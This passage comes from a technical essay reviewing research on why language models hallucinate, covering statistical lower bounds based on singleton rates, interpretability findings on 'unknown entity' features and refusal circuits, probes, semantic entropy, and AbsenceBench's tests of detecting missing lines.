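Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and T is the set of accepted texts. The last term, δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, is the gap between how often the model generates accepted texts and how often they occur in the data.

Suppose the texts are the 365 possible birthdays of one person, and a model trained on no text about this person gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the correct one, which makes err_iiv one half. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 percent, and the true error rate is 364/365, or 99.726 percent.

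The proof of the general bound uses the fact that every error the classifier accepts adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The coin-toss procedure produces such an error with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, since the error passed the threshold.

Now suppose the classifier rejects valid texts that make up a share m of the data, which adds m/2 to err_iiv. By the definition of δ, the model generates rejected texts with a probability of at least m − δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are at most |V| of them and the model gives each rejected text a probability of at most 1/|E|. The model therefore generates rejected errors with a probability of at least m − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

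Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, which is a weak form of calibration. They consider multiplying the probabilities of all accepted texts by a factor s, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. At s = 1, the loss changes at the rate p̂(T) − p(T), and the absolute value of this rate is δ. If δ is not zero, adjusting s slightly would lower the loss, and a large network should be able to find such a simple improvement.

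### How much a sample leaves out

A model can only guess at birthdays missing from its training data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often such unseen items come up, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a naturalist nets 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass.

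The estimate works because rare things that turned up once are about as common as rare things that just failed to turn up. Suppose a fact has probability q in each of N independent draws. The chance that the N draws miss it and the next draw produces it is:

q(1 − q)^N

The fact's expected contribution to the share of draws that are singletons, meaning that they occur exactly once, is:

q(1 − q)^(N−1)

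The two quantities are nearly equal for a rare fact, because the factor 1 − q is close to 1, and both are close to zero for a common fact when N is large. Summed over all facts, they differ by at most 1/N. The supplement to the *Nature* paper also bounds the estimate's random error. By Kalai and colleagues' formula, with a million draws the estimate is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass 99 percent of the time.

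### The birthday case

The theorem on "arbitrary facts" combines these two results. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from the possible ones, and no answer gives any clue to another. A training example consists of a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. Whatever the training method, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

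err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 above it is the number of valid responses (the correct answer and "I don't know").

Training reveals nothing about the answers to unseen questions, so the proof can treat those answers as if they were drawn after training. Whichever answers the classifier accepts, it will then be wrong about unseen questions half the time on average. Its misclassification rate is therefore at least about half the missing mass. The "is it valid?" bound doubles this to about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

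Take birthdays with a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates per person and a δ of zero. The term for wrong answers is 2/364, or 0.0055. The other correction depends on the number of examples:

| Training examples | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Guaranteed minimum error | Error a memorizing model can stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | None | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% | 20.1% |
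| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The last column comes from a matching result in the same theorem, which also holds with 99 percent probability. It describes a calibrated model that remembers every answer it has seen and picks a random date for everyone else:

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

With a singleton rate of 0.20, the lower bound on error stays at or below zero until there are about 330,000 training examples, and it never quite reaches 20 percent. Kalai and colleagues' summary, that such a model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts, omits the bound's correction terms, which hardly matter for training sets as large as the web.

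The singleton rate is a share of examples, not of people. If a million texts state birthdays, with 200,000 people mentioned once and 8,000 celebrities mentioned 100 times each, the singleton rate is 0.20, although 96 percent of the people appear only once. The guaranteed error applies to questions that come up in the same proportions as in the training data, so a user who asks mostly about obscure people should expect more errors.

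The errors also don't have to be about the people mentioned once, because the memorizing model gets all of those people's birthdays right and errs only on people it has never read about. Real models will usually do worse. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 100 exposures to each fact to store even one bit per parameter, so a model that has read a birthday once may well fail to recall it.

### Why abstaining escapes the bound

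Most of the assumptions make the model's task easier: every training statement is true, each fact has only one wording, and the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. The assumption that facts have no pattern makes the task harder, because it rules out working out an unseen answer from other facts.

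The bound also depends on calibration. Imagine a model that makes no errors because it recalls every birthday it has read and answers "I don't know" about everyone else. Suppose 20 percent of the questions concern people it has never read about, and the writers of the training texts always gave a date. All of the model's answers are in the accepted set T, but only 80 percent of the data are, because the writers gave dates where the model answers "I don't know". So δ is 0.20, which cancels the singleton rate, and the bound does not guarantee any errors.

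Training on prediction alone discourages a model from answering "I don't know". The writer of an obituary knows the date of birth and states it, so a model that matches the text has to state a date too. For an unseen person, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates has a loss of ln 365, or 5.9 nats. If it gives "I don't know" a probability of 90 percent and spreads the rest evenly over the dates, its loss is ln 3,650, or 8.2 nats. If a fifth of the questions are about unseen people, declining in this way raises the average loss by 0.46 nats.

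Adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't remove the problem. A calibrated model learns to decline to answer as often as the writers did, and it still has to guess wherever they gave an answer it hasn't seen.

In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a program that answers questions using a fixed database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it predicts text poorly. Post-training can move a model toward that behaviour because it no longer requires the model to match the text. The rest of their paper argues that common benchmarks discourage models from saying "I don't know" by rewarding guesses. The theorem therefore doesn't support Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that no change in rewards can help.

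### Errors about well-documented facts

When every fact appears many times, the singleton rate is zero and the arbitrary-facts bound is uninformative. This fits the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. But books and articles are listed on their authors' web pages, in CVs, in indexes and in other papers' reference lists, so few should be singletons, and invented references are still among the best-known hallucinations.

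This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model is at fault, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. That doesn't explain why the network is less reliable, but the experiments on invented biographies suggest one reason. A reference that appears ten times is not a singleton, but ten exposures may be far too few for a network to retain it.

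The more general "is it valid?" bound still covers such errors, because a classifier can be poor for reasons other than missing data. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which predict each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end with "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so if the two prompts are equally common and these are the only endings, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much data it is trained on.

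Counting letters may be a similar case. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", a word it receives as four tokens instead of eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled out the word and found one D. The two models probably had similar training data, so the better answer seems to come from a better method.

### Testing the relationship

The singleton argument first appeared in a simpler theorem by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It has no questions and no option to abstain. The model just generates statements, such as that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Each document contains at most one fact, and all the facts missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. With a probability of at least 99 percent:

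hallucination rate ≥ sr − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√N

This bound works for facts about lunches, because the possible combinations of person, food, place and reason vastly outnumber the true ones. It is useless for birthdays, because each fact has only 364 false alternatives, which makes the second correction 300/364, or about 0.82. The newer theorem reduces that correction to 2/364 and also allows for questions and abstentions.

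Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the older version. ("Monofact" means singleton.) They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each training fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year, all taken from the film database IMDb. Each model trained on 10,000 facts, and the researchers varied how often facts repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent.

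The direction is as predicted, but this is a loose test of the inequality. If all the facts are singletons, the bound is close to 100 percent minus the miscalibration, so an error rate of 50 percent is possible only if miscalibration is about 50 percent or more. Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. They chose to treat the inequality as a guide instead of checking it strictly. (Kalai and Vempala reviewed their paper for the journal that published it.)

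They also fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5 to 99.8 percent, and again found fewer hallucinations when there were fewer singletons. They then deliberately made a model less calibrated by repeating 5 percent of the training examples ten times near the end of training. In a small T5 model with a singleton rate of about 28 percent, the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40 percent. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept raising it.

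The results were different for the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current language models. Repetition late in training increased their hallucinations, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8 to 10 percent. The theorem does not predict this difference. Miao and Kearns think repetition works by making a model more likely to generate facts to which it assigns high confidence. If so, repetition improves a model's output when the prompt leaves the choice of facts open, but helps little when someone asks about a particular obscure person.

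### Inevitable errors that may never matter

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a broader conclusion with a different argument. They list all the models in some class, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define a "truth" in which the correct answer to each question sᵢ differs from the answer hᵢ gives, so every model is wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to sᵢ differs from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

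This argument assumes almost nothing about the model except that it is a computer program. Its weakness is that Xu and colleagues construct the truth to contradict the models, and nothing suggests that birthdays or capitals behave this way. They acknowledge that a model that never answers questions outside its training data never hallucinates, and that their theorem does not apply to models that consult outside databases or tools. Their more practical examples are tasks that need more computation than a model has, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, which takes at least 2^n steps.

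A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer. Suppose people ask about positive whole numbers, and the number n comes up with probability 1/2^n. A model that is wrong only about the numbers above 20 will answer about one question in a million incorrectly.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turned this observation into a theorem. Whatever the true answers are and however the questions are distributed, enough correct training data can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as we like. Their proof uses a program that stores every question and answer it has seen and returns an empty string for anything else. The program needs an impractical amount of data, because it must have seen nearly every question that anyone is likely to ask. There are about 4 × 10^28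 strings of up to 20 letters and spaces. Suzuki and colleagues use the program only to show that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the logical limit that Xu and colleagues proved.

Suzuki and colleagues' result is also compatible with the singleton bound, because the missing mass shrinks as the training data grow, and the guaranteed error shrinks with it. In Kalai and Vempala's theorem, the training documents come from the same distribution that the model has to match, although Suzuki and colleagues describe the theorem as concerning training data that differ from the real world.

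How quickly more data reduces the missing mass depends on how much of the probability belongs to rare questions. Suppose the i-th most common question has a probability proportional to 1/i^k. Ten times as much data cuts the missing mass by about two thirds if k is 2, but by only about a fifth if k is 1.1. In the second case, learning to abstain is a better way to avoid errors than waiting for more data.

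### Learning to detect errors

If a model can't avoid errors, perhaps another program could catch them. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied when a detector with unlimited time and computing power can do this. The detector starts with a list of possible worlds, each defined by which statements are true in it. It receives true statements from the actual world one at a time, and it can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if, after some finite time, it settles on the right answer about whether the model ever produces a false statement.

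A small example shows how detection can fail. Suppose the statements are numbered and the model asserts all of them. In world n, only statements 1 to n are true, and in one further world they all are. A detector that reads 1, 2, 3 and so on must eventually judge the model free of errors, because all the statements may be true. Suppose it does so after statement 50. If it then sees only repeats of the first 50, it must eventually reverse its verdict, because world 50 may be the actual one. Statement 51 can then appear, and the cycle starts again. Whoever chooses the order can keep the detector changing its verdict forever.

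Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true statements alone is possible exactly when a learner could work out which world is the actual one, a problem that is unsolvable for most collections of worlds. (They give as an unsolvable case the worlds in which only the multiples of some number i are "true". That seems to be a slip, because the greatest common divisor of the statements seen so far soon settles on i. The theorem doesn't depend on it.)

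If the detector also receives false statements labelled "false", detection becomes possible for every such collection. The detector only has to wait for a statement with that label that the model would produce, which will eventually appear if one exists.

Post-training can supply such labels, which pretraining text lacks, so this theorem gives a reason to expect post-training to help. But the theorem assumes that the labels eventually cover every statement. A finite set of labels on other people's birthdays doesn't help predict a new person's, which is why the "is it valid?" classifier fails on unseen birthdays even though its definition allows labelled errors.

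Generating can also be easier than detecting. Karbasi and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that a learner who sees only true statements can eventually produce new ones that are all true, for every countable collection of infinite worlds. This doesn't contradict what Kalai and colleagues proved, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner can keep to a safe subset of the truth, whereas a calibrated language model has to match the full range of what people write. Later work found that requiring such breadth makes generation harder, and in some cases as hard as identifying the actual world.

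### Which limits are specific to transformers

Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis doesn't rely on transformers or on predicting one word at a time. The errors come from fitting the distribution of text with finite data. A different design trained to match the same text equally well would also invent birthdays. The arguments of Xu and colleagues and of Karbasi and colleagues are even more general. None of these arguments supports Ackermann and Emanuilov's view that the transformer itself causes the errors.

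The theorems about transformers concern what these networks can compute. Karbasi and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou and by Chen, Peng and Wu, which prove that transformers cannot compose functions once the sets involved are large enough. Finding the birthplace of someone's mother is such a composition, because it applies "birthplace of" to the result of "mother of". A transformer might therefore have learned both facts and still give the wrong town. Like the trigram model's trouble with "his" and "her", this is a failure to use information, and the singleton rate would not measure it.

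## Absence: whether a model can detect that it lacks a fact

A model can avoid the bound on birthday errors by answering "I don't know" about people absent from its training data, but only if its computation differs in some way when it lacks a fact. Ackermann and Emanuilov deny that it does. In their view, a transformer gets the same weak signal about what comes next when a fact is missing as when a subject has little training data, so it produces an answer without detecting that the fact is missing.

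### Four ways to lack a fact

A fact can be missing from four places, and each calls for a different response:

| Where the fact is missing | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The capital of Atlantis | There is no such place |
| The training data | The singer of a song released after training ended | The song may be too recent |
| The model's memory | A poet's birthday, which one web page in the training data gave | I don't know |
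| The text supplied | A line left out of a copied poem | The missing line |

A model keeps no list of what it has read, so it may be unable to tell a fact it never saw from one it saw and did not retain. And if nobody has written about a certain plumber, neither a person nor a model can tell from his name alone whether he exists. It is therefore fairer to ask whether a model detects that it lacks a fact than whether it can work out why.

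### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models for attributes of each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the cases in between.

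They then used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden state at the last token of each name into directions, which researchers also call features. Each feature got a score:

score = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it)

A feature that was active on every unknown name and no known name would score 1. To find features for known names, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They wanted features that worked for all four categories, not just songs, so they chose those whose lowest score across the categories was highest. The best ones were in the middle layers.

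Most of the unknown names belonged to real things, and Wikidata doesn't show whether a model had read about them. But the features also responded to names that refer to nothing. The "unknown" feature was active on Wilson Brown, an invented player, and on the altered titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while the "known" feature was active on the real titles. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" features were active more often and the "known" features less often. So the same signal appears in the first three rows of the table.

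To find out whether the models use it, Ferrando and colleagues asked the assistant version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names and intervened in three ways:

- They added the "unknown" feature to the hidden states. The assistant then refused almost every question, and it also refused one about a famous basketball player.
- They added the "known" feature. Refusals fell slightly, and the assistant made up an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.
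- They removed the "unknown" feature by changing every matrix W that writes to the hidden states to W − W d dᵀ, where d is the feature's direction. Refusals fell sharply.

The removal is the best evidence of the three because it showed that the refusals depended on the feature without adding anything unusual to the hidden states. The additions were about twice as long as the hidden states, so they could have caused behavior that never occurs in normal use. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

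The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so next-token prediction must have produced the features before anyone trained the model to refuse. This is to be expected, because a model predicts best by recalling stored facts after a famous name and by spreading its probability over many continuations after an unfamiliar one. A model that can't tell the two kinds of name apart will make confident predictions about strangers and incur a high loss.

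The features also affect recall. Some attention heads (the parallel attention operations within a layer) move attributes from a name to the position where the model predicts the answer, and they give more weight to known names. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced that weight even for famous names.

Asking the model directly worked less well than examining its hidden states. When Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, it favoured "yes" even for names it had no information about.

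### A refusal that is on by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), part of the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic traced how features like these lead to a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model simply continued text, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him. The researchers explain the difference as follows:

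1. Any prompt in the format of a conversation activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question.
2. Any name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model recognizes the name, as with Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both groups, and the model answers.
4. If nothing suppresses them, the "can't answer" features outweigh the features that push the model to name a sport, and it apologizes.

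A mechanism like this produces a refusal unless it detects that the model has something stored, so it does not have to detect an absence. That weakens the claim that a transformer must fill in a missing fact because the absence gives it nothing to respond to.

Interventions mostly supported the explanation. When the Anthropic researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features on the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". However, strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and the interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

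The same account explains one kind of hallucination. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, replying that it could not do so with confidence. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known" features, which held back the refusal even though the model could not recall any of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model refused.

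The signal therefore mostly reflects how familiar the name is, rather than whether the model knows the fact in question. A model may have read thousands of pages about someone and still lack the fact a user wants, and the person's fame makes that gap harder to detect. The "I don't know" features can also be active when the model has the fact. Another page of the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that they become more active when the model plays a child, even though it can answer the question when it isn't playing a role.

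### Signals that hardly reach the output

When Haiku continued text outside the conversation format, nothing stopped its guess about pickleball. In *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations* (March 2026), Ruscio and Thompson argue that this problem is general, and that models reliably register uncertain inputs but the signal has little effect on what they write.

The study compared three sets of questions. Models answered the 500 factual questions with more than 85 percent accuracy. The 2,000 impossible questions were underspecified or assumed something false. The third set, labeled "hallucination," combined TruthfulQA with obscure questions from PopQA, on which accuracy was 20 to 30 percent. The impossible questions mostly test whether a model can detect that a fact does not exist, while the obscure ones test whether it can detect that it never read or did not retain a fact.

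One of their measures, local intrinsic dimensionality, estimates how many directions the hidden states spread out in around a given point. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from a hidden state to its k nearest neighbours in the same set, in increasing order, then:

dimensionality = −1 / (average of ln(r_i / r_k) over the k neighbours)

When points spread through many dimensions, most of the neighbours are nearly as far away as the furthest one. The logarithms are then close to zero, which makes the estimate large. Ruscio and Thompson used up to 20 neighbours and found:

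| Model | Factual | Hallucination set | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 15.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.7 | 12.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.4 | 14.7 | 16.8 |

The uncertain questions score about 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as the factual ones. The paper's abstract gives a ratio between 2 and 3, but only the image generator in the study reaches that, with 12.5 for paradoxical prompts and 5.0 for ordinary ones.

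They also drew a line from the average hidden state for factual questions to the average for uncertain ones. In a late layer of Qwen 2.5, the average position along this line was −22.5 for factual questions, +93.9 for the hallucination set and +125.0 for impossible questions.

To test whether this direction affects the output, the researchers pushed hidden states along it and, for comparison, along a random direction. Small pushes had about the same effect in both cases. In the late layers of Llama 3.2 3B, large pushes along the tested direction changed the most probable next token 66 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a random direction. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the figures were 16 and 15 percent. The tested direction was nearly perpendicular to the one that makes words such as "unsure" and "unknown" more probable.

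Finally, they connected the signal to the output themselves. They trained a linear classifier to recognize uncertain questions from the hidden states, then added a multiple of its estimate to the score of a word such as "unsure". The refusal rate rose from zero to 100 percent in Llama 3.2 3B and to 99.75 percent in Qwen 2.5 3B.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The two models were base models, not trained to refuse, so a starting refusal rate of zero is expected. Raising any word's score enough will make it the top choice, and Ruscio and Thompson applied the method only to uncertain questions, so the result doesn't show how many good answers it would have blocked. The classifier may also have learned to recognize types of question. Questions with false assumptions are worded differently from ordinary factual ones, and a more varied set of questions would spread the hidden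 states over more dimensions whether or not the model had the answers.

The signal does sometimes affect the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average confidence of the output was 0.047 on factual questions and about half that on the other two sets. But in Qwen 2.5 7B, it was about the same on all three (0.251, 0.244 and 0.268).

Ruscio and Thompson blame the training objective, which they say always pushes a model toward certainty. That is true of a single training text, where only one next token is correct at each position. But over many texts, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, so training rewards a model for being uncertain about a stranger's birthday, though not for writing that it is uncertain.

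### Recall, not truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that LLMs mostly don't. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 incomplete sentences based on facts from Wikidata and divided the wrong answers into two kinds. If a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", the answer has little to do with her. If it completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago", it is drawing on his strong association with that city, although he was born in Honolulu.

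To separate the two kinds, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers and "unassociated" otherwise. They then tested how well several signals could distinguish each kind from correct answers. For Llama, the AUC scores were as follows:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
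|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. They classed an error as associated when it resembled a correct answer in one respect, so their definition explains part of the contrast between associated and unassociated errors. But associated errors also resembled correct answers in parts of the computation that the definition did not use. For example, hidden states differed widely from one question to the next for both correct answers and associated errors, but stayed closer together for unassociated errors.

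Despite its title, the paper contains good evidence that models register missing facts. A model needs a signal for failed recall to detect that it has nothing stored about Brenda Johnston, and 84 percent of Llama's errors were of that kind. The signal fails when the model recalls the wrong thing. These "associated" errors were more common for famous subjects, making up about 29 percent of errors for the subjects with the most page views and about 1 percent for those with the fewest.

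Page views score nearly as high as the probes, which is another reason for caution. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asks how much a probe adds to what the question alone reveals. The test set of 784 questions separates obscure older facts from events after the training data ends. Many other tests compare easy old questions with recent ones, so a probe could do well on them just by detecting a recent date.

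Qwen3-1.7B seems to have used that shortcut itself, refusing questions because their dates looked too recent and not because it had failed to recall the answer. It refused 147 questions, all about events after its training data ended, and nearly all questions of that type name a year. It never refused a question about the obscure older facts, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. A typical one asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger).

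Before Qwen began its answer, a probe on its hidden states could predict whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best prediction from the question alone, and for Gemma 2 2B the advantage was 16.3 points. In predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct, the probe gained at most 3 points, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, however, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of trivia questions. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers had trained the model to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently and wrongly.

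Kazei also pushed Qwen's hidden states toward refusal. Most of the wrong answers then began like refusals, but only about a third ended as refusals. Forcing the opening words without changing the hidden states worked equally well. Pushing the hidden states the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers but didn't affect correct answers. In this model, the direction seems to control how an answer begins, not what the model can recall.

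Two other papers support the demand for stricter comparisons. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten simple features of the written answer predict its correctness at least as well as hidden-state probes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that hidden states from early in a model's reasoning add little to predictions of correctness across questions once those predictions account for each question's difficulty. The hidden states can still help tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, and difficulty cannot explain that result.

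### Signals in the answers

Users of a commercial model usually can't read its hidden states, but they can examine its answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. They also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether their answer would be right. These predictions only partly carried over to new kinds of questions. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) describes the self-assessments as "partially calibrated". Cheang and colleagues review later work which found that models' expressed confidence often doesn't match their accuracy.

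Token probabilities are a more direct measure, but they mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. In Kazei's test, the typical probability per token was about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in the rest, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Refusals scored among the highest, since a model can assign very high probability to the words "I don't have information about".

Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, removes the differences in wording. Software samples several answers to the same question and uses a language model to group those that imply each other. If P(m) is the share of the probability that belongs to meaning m, then:

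semantic entropy = −(sum of P(m) ln P(m) over all meanings m)

If three answers are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", they form one group and the entropy is zero. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, each answer formed its own group, for an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10. The disagreement shows that the model was guessing, but a reader who saw only one date would have no warning of this.

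Measuring entropy across the meanings of repeated answers works when a model has no stored answer and gives a different one each time. A model that always names Chicago as Obama's birthplace would have an entropy of zero despite being wrong. Cheang and colleagues found that consistency-based methods also struggle with such associated errors, where the wrong answer is closely linked to the subject. Entropy can also be high when the answers are correct. If someone asks for a paper by a productive researcher, ten correct answers may name ten different papers.

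### Lines missing from a document

A model doesn't need information about its own memory to detect that a fact is missing from a supplied text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about 10 percent of the lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code.

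They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of listed lines that were really missing) with recall (the share of missing lines that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that lists every line of the poem as missing has a recall of 100 percent but a precision of 10 percent, so its F1 is 18 percent. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 percent with extended reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6 percent. No model scored above 40 percent on code. But when the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems instead of removing lines, the three models they tested found nearly all the inserted lines.

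Fu and colleagues suspect that attention makes deleted lines hard to detect. Each token in an inserted line has a key that a query can match, but a deleted line has no key. Softmax may add to the difficulty, because it makes the attention weights add up to one even when the copy doesn't contain the line being checked for. Attention then returns a mixture of other lines, when an empty result would be more useful.

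To test their idea, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. The average scores rose considerably:

| Model | Gaps unmarked | Gaps marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |

This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because a marker would make the task easier for a human reader too. Transformers also have ways around the problem. A gap leaves a trace in the surrounding text, since line 9 of the poem now follows line 7. Transformers can also direct unneeded attention to a token that carries little information. In Ruscio and Thompson's measurements, the last token in Llama 3.1 8B gave about 70 percent of its attention to the first token of the text, though in Qwen3 32B it gave only 1 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 96 percent on sequences of numbers, which would be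 hard to explain if transformers could not represent gaps at all.

The scores are also old. The leaderboard on AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* page is still headed by models from 2025, several generations behind the current ones, so it doesn't show what today's models can do. Extended reasoning already helped a little in 2025, but it used about 8,000 extra tokens per task. The models may have been copying out the original to compare it line by line.

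Fu and colleagues suggest that hallucinations may stem from the same difficulty noticing what is absent. Haiku's refusal mechanism is a reason to doubt this. A deleted line is hard to detect because it leaves no token in the prompt, whereas an unfamiliar name is in the prompt and can activate features of its own.

### Obscure or invented

Something inside a transformer can correspond to ignorance, so Ackermann and Emanuilov are wrong if they mean that nothing does. Gemma learned one such feature from prediction alone, and removing it made the model stop refusing many questions about unknown names. Cheang and colleagues' probes could usually detect when Llama was answering without having recalled anything about the subject.

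Their claim that a transformer can't distinguish sparse data from a missing fact is narrower, and these experiments don't settle it. Gemma's "unknown" feature was active for both real and invented songs. Ruscio and Thompson did find obscure and impossible questions in different positions, but those questions also differed in wording. A direct test would ask identical questions about real people mentioned once or twice in an open training set and invented people with equally common names. If a probe on the hidden states could separate the two groups, the claim would be false. If it couldn't, the result would have little bearing on hallucination, because "I don't know" is an acceptable answer about either group.

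A more important weakness in practice is that familiarity with a subject can lead a model to answer a question when it lacks the fact. A model can detect that it lacks a fact most easily when the question is about a complete stranger, and less easily when it is about a little-known detail of someone famous, such as the title of a paper by Karpathy. This partly reverses the prediction that a transformer is least able to detect a gap where its data are sparsest.

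## Abstention: whether training can make a model say "I don't know"

A model may give an answer even when it detects a gap in its memory. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but "I don't know" would also have been a good reply.

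A transformer must always continue the text, but it can continue with "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov call a refusal learned in training "just another token sequence". "Paris" is also a token sequence, and it can still be the right answer to a question. A model abstains well if it declines the questions it would get wrong and answers the rest.

### Why most tests reward guessing

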